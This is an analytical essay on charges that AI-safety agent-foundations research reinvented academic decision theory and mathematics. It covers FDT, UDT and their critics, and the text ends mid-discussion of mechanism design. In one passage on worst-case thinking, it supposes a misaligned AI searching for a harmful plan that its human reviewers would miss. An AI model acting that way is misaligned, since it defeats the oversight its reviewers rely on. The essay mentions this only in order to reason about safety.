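# The different-questions defense of alignment theory against charges of reinvention

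## What is agent theory in AI safety accused of having reinvented?

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized agents. An agent is anything that forms beliefs about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and an idealized agent is one without the incidental details of a particular brain or machine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began most of this work in the hope of making advanced AI reliable. Many of the topics are older than MIRI. Philosophers and economists have long studied rational choice, and logicians have long studied self-reference. The reinvention charge, made by academics and some people within AI safety, is that parts of agent foundations present existing academic results, ideas or terms as new.

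### The research programme

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces today's field of AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act on human values, to the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI 25 years ago. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took its present name in 2013 and, according to a commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), turned to technical research the same year.

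In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described three challenges for this research to address: how to create an agent that reliably pursues its assigned goals, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers improve its design, since they will make mistakes early on. Most of their open problems fall under the first challenge, where they focused on four topics. Realistic world-models concern an agent that is part of the world it is learning about. Decision theory concerns what makes an action the best one available. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a mathematical statement that has a definite answer the reasoner has not yet computed or proved. Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, concerns how an agent can trust a smarter successor whose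 actions it cannot work out in advance.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a foundation for general intelligence, not a practical design for such an agent. They modeled it on Claude Shannon's 1950 description of chess in terms of game trees and backtracking. Building the full tree is infeasible, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program. They wanted the foundation in place before anyone built a system whose mistakes could kill people.

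MIRI also explained that it had chosen problems partly by whether it thought the area was "uncrowded". It left out program verification, for example, although it considered it crucial, because an active community was already working on it. Much of the reinvention charge is that people were already working in some of the areas MIRI thought were uncrowded.

Agent theory is hard to place among the established disciplines. Alex Altair (2025) writes in *Agent foundations* that the field studies a real-world phenomenon using methods that are almost entirely mathematical, "or arguably philosophical", and that the right mathematical objects are still in doubt. This may be partly why no single literature is the obvious one to search for earlier results.

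In 2024 MIRI gave up the programme it had started, as its leaders turned towards policy and public communication. Abram Demski, a member of the Agent Foundations team, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that they had eliminated the team. A MIRI staff member, replying to questions under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, said that the leadership did not have enough hope in this research to keep supporting it, though he thought it better for the research to exist.

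The remaining effort was small and scattered. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that two branches of the theory, tiling agents and natural abstractions, have one to ten full-time equivalents each, and that the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has three. These numbers are rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but the figure for the everyday work of adjusting the behaviour of existing models is more than 500.

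Some of the old team has since joined Resolution, a nonprofit whose founders come from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen lists the members as himself, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and says that they will continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon.

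### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the easiest way to explain the programme's contribution to decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it roughly as follows. A transparent box, A, contains $1,000, and an opaque box, B, contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. She has already made her prediction and left. Should the agent take both boxes or only B?

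Yudkowsky and Soares treat the rival theories as different ways of filling in one formula. With no prior observations to take into account, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σⱼ P(*a* ↪ *o*ⱼ) · U(*o*ⱼ)

where the *o*ⱼ are the possible outcomes, U gives the value of each, and P(*a* ↪ *o*ⱼ) is the probability that the outcome *o*ⱼ comes about in the hypothetical case where the agent does *a*. The theories differ over how the agent should construct that hypothetical case.

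Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. She imagines changing her act and whatever it causes, and holds everything else fixed, including the contents of box B, because the predictor has already left. If *p* is her probability that B is full, taking B alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she takes both whatever *p* is.

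Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected value when the act is treated as evidence about the outcome. P(*a* ↪ *o*ⱼ) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. If the predictor is 99% accurate whichever way the agent chooses, taking B alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, so the agent takes B alone.

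Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. Under FDT, the agent chooses as if selecting the output of the mathematical function that her decision computes, wherever that function is computed. An accurate predictor has a model of the agent, which is in effect a second copy of the function. So when the agent imagines the function giving a different output, she also imagines a different prediction. The calculation gives the same result as under EDT, and she takes only B.

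FDT and EDT recommend different choices in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself does no harm. On the standard reading, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent who enjoys smoking would smoke, because the lesion contains no model of her decision and does not vary with it.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, she takes only box B. In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills B if and only if the predictor expects the agent to leave A behind on seeing two full boxes. Agents who follow CDT or EDT take both boxes when they see that both are full,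 but a UDT agent leaves the $1,000 in A because doing so is part of the policy that was best *ex ante*, before she learned which situation she was in.

Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent also leaves the $1,000, and FDT is not sharply distinct from UDT. In Rob Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Garrabrant sorts decision theories by three independent choices: whether an agent identifies with her algorithm or her physical body, whether she evaluates options causally or evidentially, and whether she updates on what she has seen. He says FDT is mostly about identifying with the algorithm. Bensinger understands "FDT" as an umbrella term for theories resembling UDT, while Demski allows for versions of FDT that do update. So when critics compare these theories with philosophers' proposals, it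 matters which feature they claim to have found in an earlier author.

### Three charges and four pairs

Critics often make several complaints at once. *Alignment Gaps*, a post on the forum LessWrong about alignment research in general, argues that researchers who neglect the established literature risk reinventing what is already known, miss the chance to build on existing science and fail to give credit. A researcher might be guilty of some of these but not others, and each complaint needs different evidence to settle it.

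The priority charge is that the result already existed. Settling it requires checking whether the earlier work contains the later work. A full bibliography doesn't rebut the charge, because a researcher can cite a predecessor and still prove the same theorem.

The citation charge is that an author did not mention earlier work. The evidence is the text and its reference list. The charge can hold even against a wholly original result, if its author left out closely related work that readers needed to know about.

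The naming charge is that an old idea got a new name. Readers who search for one term may then miss what other people have written under the other. The name "FDT" raised questions even though the participants in Bensinger's exchange take it as given that Dai's UDT came first. Bensinger explains that "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on and had come to refer to very different things. He also quotes Soares, who says that Dai does not endorse the FDT paper's emphasis on counterfactuals over causal graphs, and that this is one reason for using a different name and for not citing Dai much.

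Four pairs of ideas come up most often in connection with the charge:

- Updateless choice and resolute choice: the philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that a rational agent can adopt a plan and carry it through even where another act would look better if she were choosing afresh.
- Cartesian frames and Chu spaces: Garrabrant's frames consist of a set of options for the agent, a set for the environment and a function from each pair to a resulting world, which is the structure that mathematicians call a Chu space.
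- Tiling agents and the Gödel machine: theorists of tiling ask when an agent can approve a successor that reasons as it does, and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement.
- Natural abstractions and causal abstraction: John Wentworth's hypothesis is that very different minds will settle on the same high-level concepts, and researchers on causality have their own theory of when a high-level model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one.

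The resemblance is closer in some of the four cases than in others. Cartesian frames are mathematically identical to Chu spaces, and Garrabrant said so when he presented them as an application of Chu spaces to agency. This answers the charge of failing to cite earlier work, but leaves open what the new name and application add.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly acknowledge their predecessors in decision theory. They call FDT "an entirely new decision theory", but on the next page they write that many people had explored ideas reminiscent of it, and they name Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham, Gary Drescher and David Gauthier alongside Dai and Yudkowsky's own earlier work. The sentence listing these names does not mention McClennen, who developed resolute choice. They claim as their contribution a single simple rule that lets an agent outperform both CDT and EDT without special adjustments for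 each problem.

On self-modification, Soares and Fallenstein trace the general idea of a machine that improves itself to the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 and to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. They single out a narrower problem, which they call the Löbian obstacle. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on formal proof has trouble certifying a successor that relies on the same kind of proof. Whether tiling repeats the Gödel machine depends largely on whether one compares their ambitions, which are much the same, or this particular difficulty.

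The link between natural abstractions and causal abstraction comes from a third party, Arb Research. Their review lists "Causal Abstractions" among the related topics in its entry on natural abstractions, and lists papers on causal abstraction separately, with work on interpreting neural networks. This cross-reference is evidence that the two subjects are related, but not that either contains the other's results.

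Those who carry on the programme also acknowledge the general overlap. Gillen writes that its questions overlap with ones long studied in philosophy, economics, mathematics and computer science. But overlapping questions don't imply repeated answers, and much of the argument is about whether the questions were really the same.

According to the different-questions defense, the later work does not repeat the earlier work because the earlier work answered a different question. Soares and Fallenstein gave an early form of this defense in 2014. Its proponents hold that philosophers ask what is rational and economists ask how people behave, whereas researchers in agent foundations ask how to build an agent, with what algorithm and what guarantees.

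## What does the reply claim, and do the researchers it defends accept it?

The different-questions defense uses the same few premises to answer all three charges: that agent foundations repeated known results, failed to cite them and renamed them. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. Academics asked which choices are rational, or how people in fact choose.
2. Researchers in agent foundations asked which agent to build, by what algorithm and with what guarantees.
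3. An answer to the academics' question does not settle the builders' question.

Conclusion on priority: the later work does not repeat the earlier work.

Conclusion on citation: the later authors owed the earlier literature little.

Conclusion on naming: the later authors may use their own words.

None of these conclusions follows from the premises alone. To reach the conclusion on priority, a defender must also assume, falsely, that answers to different questions are always different results. Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames to understand agency, but they are Chu spaces, which mathematicians had studied for other reasons. The difference in questions shows at most that his application was new. A defender also needs a literature search to establish the premise about academics, because it fails for any topic on which even one economist or computer scientist had already asked the builders'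 question.

The conclusion about citation depends on the rule that authors need to cite only earlier work on their own question. Few researchers follow this rule, since most also cite the sources of their methods and examples, and the views they reject. An author who wants to persuade readers that her question is new also has to say what the old one was, which is hard to do without citing the people who asked it.

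To justify new names, a defender needs some reason to think that the existing words would mislead, because people can ask new questions in old words. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, discuss Newcomb's problem, CDT and EDT in the philosophers' own terms. So the defense could fail against the charge about naming even if it succeeds against another.

### Constructive, algorithmic and worst-case questions

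The premise about agent foundations combines three ways the builders' question might differ from the academics' question. The builders' question might be constructive, algorithmic or worst-case, and a question can be any one of these without being the others.

A constructive question is one that people answer by exhibiting the thing asked for, not only by proving that it exists or judging it. The board game Hex gives a small example. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect her own pair of opposite sides. The game cannot end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. Suppose the second player had it. Then the first player could put a stone anywhere and follow that strategy from then on, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the first player has the winning strategy. This proves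 that she can force a win, but it doesn't identify a single winning move. In the same way, a proof that some reliable agent is possible would not give engineers a design for one.

An algorithmic question is one whose answer must be a procedure that a computer could in principle run. Any program either stops eventually or runs forever, so "Does this program stop?" always has a right answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program. A decision theory might likewise pick out the rational act in every situation even though no program could always find it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, is constructive in a loose sense because it has an exact formula, but it isn't algorithmic because no computer could carry out the calculation.

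A worst-case question is whether a guarantee holds against every environment or opponent in a stated class. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, gives the example of the inventors of public-key encryption, who asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message they exchanged. That assumption is usually too pessimistic, but a method that works under it also works in any milder case.

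Shlegeris thinks that alignment researchers often conflate different reasons for assuming the worst. If a misaligned AI is searching for a harmful plan that its human reviewers will miss, a single gap in their checks may be enough, so closing most of the gaps isn't much progress. The process that trains the AI isn't searching for dangerous models, so the risk there depends on how common they are. If half of the models that training might find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be one half. A guarantee against every case is therefore needed for the misaligned AI's search but not for training. The cryptographers had a different reason for assuming the worst, which was to solve the problem as generally as possible. A commenter on Shlegeris's post adds that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one.

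So worst-case reasoning alone is a weak basis for the defense. It may well separate some alignment research from philosophers' discussions of Newcomb's problem, but not from computer science, where Shlegeris found his example.

### Christiano and Garfinkel

Paul Christiano, who has a PhD in theoretical computer science and was then working on alignment at OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the defense in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Robert Wiblin asked him why philosophers had not taken up the newer decision theories. Christiano replied that the two communities have different projects, and that people building AI systems study decision theory to understand how we make decisions well enough to encode the process in a machine. He thought philosophers would not disagree about which agent to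 build, though that claim needs separate examination. He saw the remaining difference as mostly about which questions are interesting and what words like "right" mean.

He applied this explanation of different projects only to updatelessness, one of two axes along which he sorts decision theories. That axis concerns whether the agent updates on what she has observed, and the other runs from causal to evidential. He saw no sharp split between the communities on the causal-evidential axis. CDT has a majority among philosophers, though not an overwhelming one, and the people he called "rationalists", the online community around LessWrong, disagree about it too. If he is right, the defense covers Dai's central idea but not everything in FDT, which also has a new account of which hypotheticals an agent should consider.

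Even there, Christiano allowed that the two sides might disagree about some facts. In the problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a stranded traveler in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. Once she is at the cash machine, she has been rescued and has nothing to gain by paying. Christiano was open to the thought that someone who seems to be at the cash machine may really be inside the driver's head, as part of his prediction. Whether she is there is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on what one means by "right".

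Christiano also said it is fine for the communities to develop different uses of the language if they don't have to talk to each other much. This supports the conclusion on naming, but only under that condition. The remarks are also fairly weak evidence of a considered position. Wiblin had expected to cover the subject in half an hour, and he and Harris moved the segment to an outtake because they found it "too confusing and confused" to keep in the episode.

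In the main interview, Christiano said he usually thinks of an academic field in terms of its tools and its sense of what counts as progress, not the problems it studies. In computer science, statisticians, theorists and experimentalists may all attack the same problem in their own ways, and he considers this a reasonable division of labor. Applied to decision theory, his view complicates the defense because it suggests that philosophers and alignment researchers may be asking the same question with different tools. In that case the later work could still be original, but alignment researchers would have more reason to read the earlier work.

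Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford who is sympathetic to CDT, gave a more exact version in an online discussion later in 2019. He distinguished a criterion of rightness, a standard for which acts are rational, from a decision procedure, the process by which an agent actually makes choices. For CDT, he called the criterion R_CDT and the procedure P_CDT. R_CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if its effects have the highest expected value of those available. P_CDT is a procedure that outputs only decisions that satisfy R_CDT. A similar pair exists for any other criterion. For an example outside decision theory, he contrasted the claim that hedonistic utilitarianism is correct, which can be true or false, with the practice of deciding by tossing a coin, which is something an agent does.

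According to Garfinkel, philosophers who defend "CDT" mostly mean R_CDT, while alignment researchers who attack it mostly mean P_CDT. Someone who believes R_CDT need not think anyone should build an agent that runs P_CDT, because building a different agent may have better effects. So Garfinkel did not think AI safety researchers had a pressing need to engage with the academic literature on decision theory. He added that they have even less reason to if no criterion of rightness is correct, since the literature would then be about a question with no real answer.

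This is the fullest support either of them gives for the conclusion on citation, but it has a gap, because a reader can learn from a literature without caring about its main question. Philosophers who argue over criteria have worked out what various rules recommend in dozens of test cases, and someone designing a procedure will want to know that.

None of Christiano, Garfinkel and Shlegeris claims all three features. Christiano and Garfinkel both claim the algorithmic one, since they want something that can go into a machine. They also imply the constructive one, because whoever builds an agent has to produce it, though neither contrasts this with merely proving that a good agent exists. Neither appeals to worst-case guarantees. Shlegeris does, but he is writing about alignment in general, not answering a charge of reinvention.

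### Bensinger's rejection

MIRI's staff disagreed about the defense. Shlegeris, who worked there in 2019, leaned towards it. He guessed that academic decision theorists were unenthusiastic because they cared less than he did about how to write down a theory that would have good outcomes if he created an agent that used it. But he wondered whether Christiano was being too charitable to the academics.

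Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, rejected it in the same discussion. He argued that asking what makes a decision good inside an AI is the same as asking what makes one good inside a brain. He compared decision theory with arithmetic, where people and calculators use different methods to add numbers but the same rules determine whether they have added correctly. He also saw no deep difference between a human building an AI to solve a problem, an AI building a second AI, and a person improving her own reasoning and so delegating to her future self.

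He also argued that the two sides give conflicting advice. If engineers learned to run exact copies of human brains on computers, a supporter of CDT could face a real prisoner's dilemma against her own copy. Yudkowsky and Soares give payoffs for a dilemma of this kind: $1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. Under CDT she defects, since her choice has no effect on her copy's choice and defecting is worth an extra $1,000 either way. Under FDT she cooperates, because she and her copy are computing the same function and will reach the same conclusion. These recommendations conflict, which they wouldn't do if the theories answered unrelated questions.

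Garfinkel agreed with Bensinger that it makes no difference whether a decision happens in an AI or a brain. He said that his distinction was between criteria and procedures, which can differ for humans too. So the argument from arithmetic refutes a crude version of the defense, on which philosophers study people and safety researchers study machines, but it does not refute Garfinkel's version.

Bensinger replied to that version that MIRI researchers care mainly about the criterion. He distinguished a rule that prescribes an output, however the agent arrives at it, from a rule that prescribes a series of mental steps. He said that FDT is the first kind, which is part of why it is called "functional" and not "algorithmic". A mathematical function is defined by which output goes with each input, so many different algorithms can compute the same one. An FDT agent can therefore cooperate with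 another agent whose choices match its own in the relevant cases, whatever computation produces them. If Bensinger is right, the algorithmic feature that Christiano and Garfinkel both rely on isn't central to MIRI's best-known decision theory.

He granted that MIRI researchers talk about algorithms a lot, and he wished philosophers would do so more, because writing out an algorithm has often clarified what a rule prescribes. But he pointed out that philosophers do it too. In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities, and Death, who predicts people's movements well, is waiting in the one he predicted the man would choose. As soon as the man leans towards one city, CDT favors the other. The philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius responded with step-by-step procedures for settling on a choice. Bensinger placed MIRI's work within an existing philosophical tradition that judges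 theories of choice by how well the agents who use them do.

Garfinkel acknowledged that one could turn that standard into a criterion of rightness, under which an act is rational only if the procedure with the best expected results over the agent's lifetime would have chosen it. He said this would diverge significantly from mainstream academic opinion, and that academic decision theorists should care a lot about whether it is true. If MIRI was proposing such a criterion, it was answering the philosophers' question, so by Garfinkel's own reasoning the defense fails for that work.

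The FDT paper mostly supports Bensinger. In the abstract, Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT as a "normative principle for action" and promise philosophical justifications for it as a normative theory of decision-making. They don't mention artificial intelligence. In the overview, they first complain that CDT and EDT are unsuitable "as theories of normative rationality", and only then question their usefulness in real-world applications. They also say that a rational agent is one who follows a particular decision procedure, which gives some support to the other reading, but this makes following a procedure part of the definition of rationality, so it's still a claim about what is rational. Garfinkel himself thought that the abstract had understandably led philosophers to read FDT as an answer to their own question and to criticize it as such.

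### What the research was for

The premise that agent foundations is about building an agent is also too narrow. Soares and Fallenstein said in 2014 that they wanted a foundation for general intelligence, not a practical design. Bensinger was blunter in *Comment on decision theory* (2018). He wrote that MIRI was working on decision theory because counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination were still confusing, which showed how poorly people understood good reasoning. The purpose was not to make sure that advanced AI systems would be "decision-theoretic". An engineer who doesn't know probability theory might still build a machine that reasons about probabilities, as evolution did with humans, but she couldn't tell in advance which designs were promising or find the root cause when something went wrong.

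In the same post, Bensinger quotes Soares, who gives a more mathematical reason. Soares treats the whole AI problem as one of taking a function

*f* : *Q* → ℝ

and finding an input that makes its output large. *Q* encodes the actions that the AI might take next, and *f*(*a*) is how good the universe is if the AI takes action *a*. A theory of logical uncertainty is needed for the search, because nobody can simply calculate *f* for every action. Decision theory is needed at an earlier stage, to pick the right *f*, since "if the AI takes action *a*" can mean several things. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the EDT version of *f* is larger for taking one box, and the CDT version is larger for taking both.

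Soares's account doesn't fit the defense very well. Searching for a good action is a builder's task, but supporters of CDT and EDT have argued for decades about which *f* is right. So on his account, the academics' question is part of the builders' question.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that even people within AI safety disagreed about how this research was supposed to help. "Highly reliable agent designs" is another name for MIRI's programme in agent foundations. From published and informal writing and from talking to experts, they collected four arguments for it:

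- Incidental utility: the research is of some use for safety, whether or not it is the most important work to do. Dai, for instance, thought that decision theory could help people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures in AI systems.
- Deconfusion: people have to become less confused about agency before they can hope to align advanced AI, even if no exact theory comes out of it.
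- Precise specification: the research will yield a theory of rationality exact enough to build an agent from the ground up.
- Prediction: the research will yield a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any given agent will do, including one that other people built by methods nobody understands.

Only the goal of precise specification matches the premise that researchers asked which agent to build. Rice and Manheim found this goal in the writings of Demski, who expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, but they were careful not to say that he was working towards this himself. They attributed the goal of deconfusion to Yudkowsky, Bensinger, Demski and Soares. They could not name a MIRI researcher whose goal was prediction, although Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, has said that it is his.

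They use logical quantifiers to explain the difference between building and predicting. Let *P*(*x*) mean that we can understand and predict, to a satisfactory degree, how the AI system *x* will act. To build a safe agent, we need a theory under which *P*(*x*) is true for at least one *x*. To predict arbitrary agents, we need a theory under which *P*(*x*) is true for all *x*, which is much more demanding. The first resembles a constructive question, as long as someone actually produces the agent. The second resembles a worst-case question because it allows no exceptions, but it covers all agents rather than all the environments they might face.

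People with different aims can ask the same question. An insurer and a doctor may both ask how long smokers live, and both can find the answer in the same table. Likewise, someone who studies counterfactuals to make AI safer can be asking exactly what a philosopher of counterfactuals asks. Rice and Manheim say that several of the topics, above all decision theory, are active research areas in philosophy, mathematics and computer science. They see the difference in decision theory as one of emphasis, in that academics mostly compare CDT with EDT, while MIRI's researchers worked almost entirely on FDT.

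One of the statements they collected gives the defense some support. Demski wrote in 2018 that he didn't think there was a true rationality, or a true decision theory, "out there in the world", and that he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused even after accepting this. If philosophers are looking for the one correct criterion, Demski is looking for something else. But philosophers also debate whether such a criterion exists. Bensinger made a similar point about Christiano's claim that the dispute was largely about words. He said that showing a disagreement is merely verbal is itself typical analytic philosophy.

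### MacAskill's objection

The distinction between criteria and procedures can also count against the work it is meant to defend. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates the distinction with chess. The criterion for winning is checkmating the opponent's king, but a player who thought only about that criterion would play badly. She does better by following rules such as not bringing her queen out too early.

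MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, then examines Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument, that FDT achieves more utility than its rivals. He finds that they measure this in several ways. Sometimes they compare agents who follow each theory, sometimes they average over many repetitions of one dilemma, and sometimes they count what the agent would have received if she had observed something different. He concludes that they are most often looking for the theory that would produce the most utility over an agent's lifetime if she ran it. If so, they are asking for the best decision procedure, and judging individual acts only by whether they conform to it. But CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness that assess acts directly. MacAskill therefore says that FDT is "not playing the same game", and finds it odd to spend a whole paper comparing the three as rivals.

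This makes the defense hard to use for FDT. If FDT answers only the design question, it need not repeat what philosophers have said about rational acts, but its success doesn't show that CDT and EDT are wrong about those acts. If it competes with CDT and EDT, it answers the philosophers' question, and earlier philosophers' proposals count as precedents. A defender could say that FDT answers both questions, as Yudkowsky and Soares's text suggests, but its answer to the philosophers' question would still be open to the charge of reinvention.

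MacAskill doubts that FDT is a good answer to the design question either. The best procedure depends on what the world is like. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to adopt any other theory. No human could do the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT require at every moment, so the best procedure for a real agent consists mostly of rough rules. If the question is what to code into an AI, he expects the answer to be "far messier" than any of the three theories and to depend on the AI's computing resources. So even if alignment researchers were asking a new question, a theory as simple as FDT may not answer it.

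Demski replied that the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility according to the prior, meaning the probabilities the agent held before observing anything. UDT meets this standard by definition, and he thought it showed more clearly than FDT what MIRI's researchers wanted. MacAskill, who had seen the idea in Demski's comments on a draft, objected with an example. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. By Demski's standard, it seems she should still choose avocado, because she originally expected to prefer it.

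Demski answered that the standard applies to policies, which can depend on what the agent learns. Suppose she began 60% confident she would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. By her prior, the policy of always taking avocado has an expected value of 0.6. The policy of tasting both and taking the one she prefers has an expected value of 1, so the standard favors hummus after all.

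His standard suits someone who has to design an agent before knowing what it will encounter, and it makes the design question much clearer than the FDT paper does. MacAskill thought it striking that the paper doesn't mention this standard. Demski said this was because the paper deliberately concentrates on cases where logical uncertainty makes "expected utility according to the prior" hard to define. He claimed that UDT is optimal by this standard in single-player games, but said that the claim doesn't cover multiplayer games or logical uncertainty.

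## Had philosophy, economics and computer science left the design question alone?

People in philosophy, economics and computer science had all asked something very like the design question, which is what agent or program to build, given the situations it will face. But they usually took as given some part of the problem that alignment researchers have to solve. The different-questions defense implies that philosophers and economists were not asking the design question, and it leaves out computer scientists, who build programs.

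### Prescriptive decision theory

Decision theory is commonly divided into normative work, on how an ideally rational person would choose, and descriptive work, on how real people do choose. The defense places philosophers in the first group and economists in the second. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, added prescriptive work, on how to help real people, with their limited attention and mixed feelings, make better choices.

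One of their examples comes from a study in which patients, students and physicians imagined having lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Under treatment A, 10 of every 100 patients die during treatment and 38 are alive after five years. Under treatment B, nobody dies during treatment, but only 26 are alive after five years. B was preferred by 61% of people when the researchers gave the figures as deaths, but by only 37% when they gave the same figures as survivals. This finding is descriptive. A normative theorist can add that the choice shouldn't depend on the wording, but a patient can't work out from that which treatment to have.

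A prescriptive analyst might ask the patient to imagine an urn of 100 balls, one of which will decide her fate. Each ball has two labels, one giving the outcome under treatment A and the other the outcome under treatment B. The analyst can arrange the labels so that 78 balls have the same outcome under both treatments, and the patient can ignore those. On the remaining 22, A means death during treatment on 10 balls and survival beyond five years on 12, while B means death within the first year on one ball and death between the first and fifth years on 21. This is close to a much simpler choice between certain death one to five years from now and an even chance of dying in treatment or living past five years. If she prefers the even chance, she should have treatment A.

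Bell and colleagues judge the three kinds of work by different tests. A descriptive model should fit the choices people make, a normative model should be an acceptable idealization of rational choice, and a prescriptive model should help people decide better. The last test is close to a builder's test, but someone designing an AI doesn't start with a client. A prescriptive analyst does, and tries to improve the client's choices without distorting the way she already thinks.

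Their account of economics partly supports the defense. They write that most economic models of utility-maximizing people are "first-cut" approximations of how people behave, not advice. They also note that some economists wanted to know how to make a small economy work better, for example by changing who learns what, but left the person who sets the rules out of the model.

This practical interest predates 1988. In a review of psychological research on decisions, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) wrote that much of the field was concerned with evaluating and developing ways to improve behavior, which they described as "a strong engineering orientation".

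### Two philosophers who thought like engineers

The philosopher Preston Greene compares the decision theorist to an engineer when inventing theories and to a scientist when testing them. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) proposes judging theories by thought experiments. The theorist writes down what the agent believes, imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and works out how well agents do on average. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, neither the agent's act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so she only loses some pleasure by following a theory that rules out smoking.

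If an experimenter varies only the act in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes earns an extra $1,000. If she instead varies the agent's decision theory, agents whose theory recommends taking one box tend to get $1 million, and the others tend to get $1,000. Greene thinks this explains why many people in fields related to AI would take only one box even when they can see that both are full. He notes that Frank Arntzenius had called such people "insane".

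Greene places himself in a line of philosophers that includes David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham. He had already taken up standard theory's preference for the moment of decision in his dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013). He also treats FDT, which he read in manuscript, as a possible solution to a problem within this programme.

He also has a version of the approach for limited agents. The theorist fixes a set of decision problems, the agent's abilities and the time the agent has to calculate, then looks for the theory with the best weighted average of results. A software engineer could be given essentially the same task.

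But Greene excludes two kinds of case that a builder needs to consider. In the first, a predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born, so the agent's decision theory can't have caused the prediction, though whatever produced the agent might have. Greene says that an experiment on this case would measure the success of an "agent generator", which he calls a fascinating question in some contexts but not a question about the agent's rationality. He also excludes cases where people reward or punish an agent for the theory she holds, rather than for what she does or would do. This would rule out MacAskill's example of a world where people burn followers of FDT, but an engineer who expected to deploy a system in such a world would have to consider it.

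Greene's work is evidence for both sides. It shows that a philosopher can invent decision theories and test them by results, but Greene also distinguishes this from choosing which agent to make, which is roughly the distinction the defense needs.

John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, took up the design question. From the 1980s he wrote a program called OSCAR that was meant to reason as a rational agent should, and he described the project in books such as *How to Build a Person* (1989). OSCAR's reasoning was defeasible, meaning it drew conclusions it might later have to withdraw. If an object looks red, OSCAR concludes that it is red. If OSCAR is then told that a red light is shining on the object, it withdraws the conclusion, because things look red under a red light whatever their color.

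Having to run the theory on a computer changed it. In a rich enough language, no procedure can list exactly the conclusions that will survive every later objection. A program therefore can't wait to finish reasoning before it acts, so OSCAR acts on the conclusions it has justified so far. In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), which Greene cites as work on non-ideal agents, Pollock argued that real agents cannot search all possible plans for the best one, so they should adopt plans that are good enough and keep improving them.

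Pollock, a philosopher, asked a question about rationality that was both constructive and algorithmic. He wanted to understand human rationality well enough to reproduce it in a machine. He did not try to guarantee that a machine more capable than its builders would serve their goals.

### Economists who design the rules

Economists have worked on design for even longer. In mechanism design, they start with the result they want and look for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. This reverses ordinary game theory, in which they start with the rules and predict what the players will do.

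Suppose a seller wants an item to go to whoever values it most but doesn't know how much anyone values it. If the highest bidder pays what she bid, bidders have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, and how much less depends on their guesses about the other bidders. In 1961 William Vickrey analyzed an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

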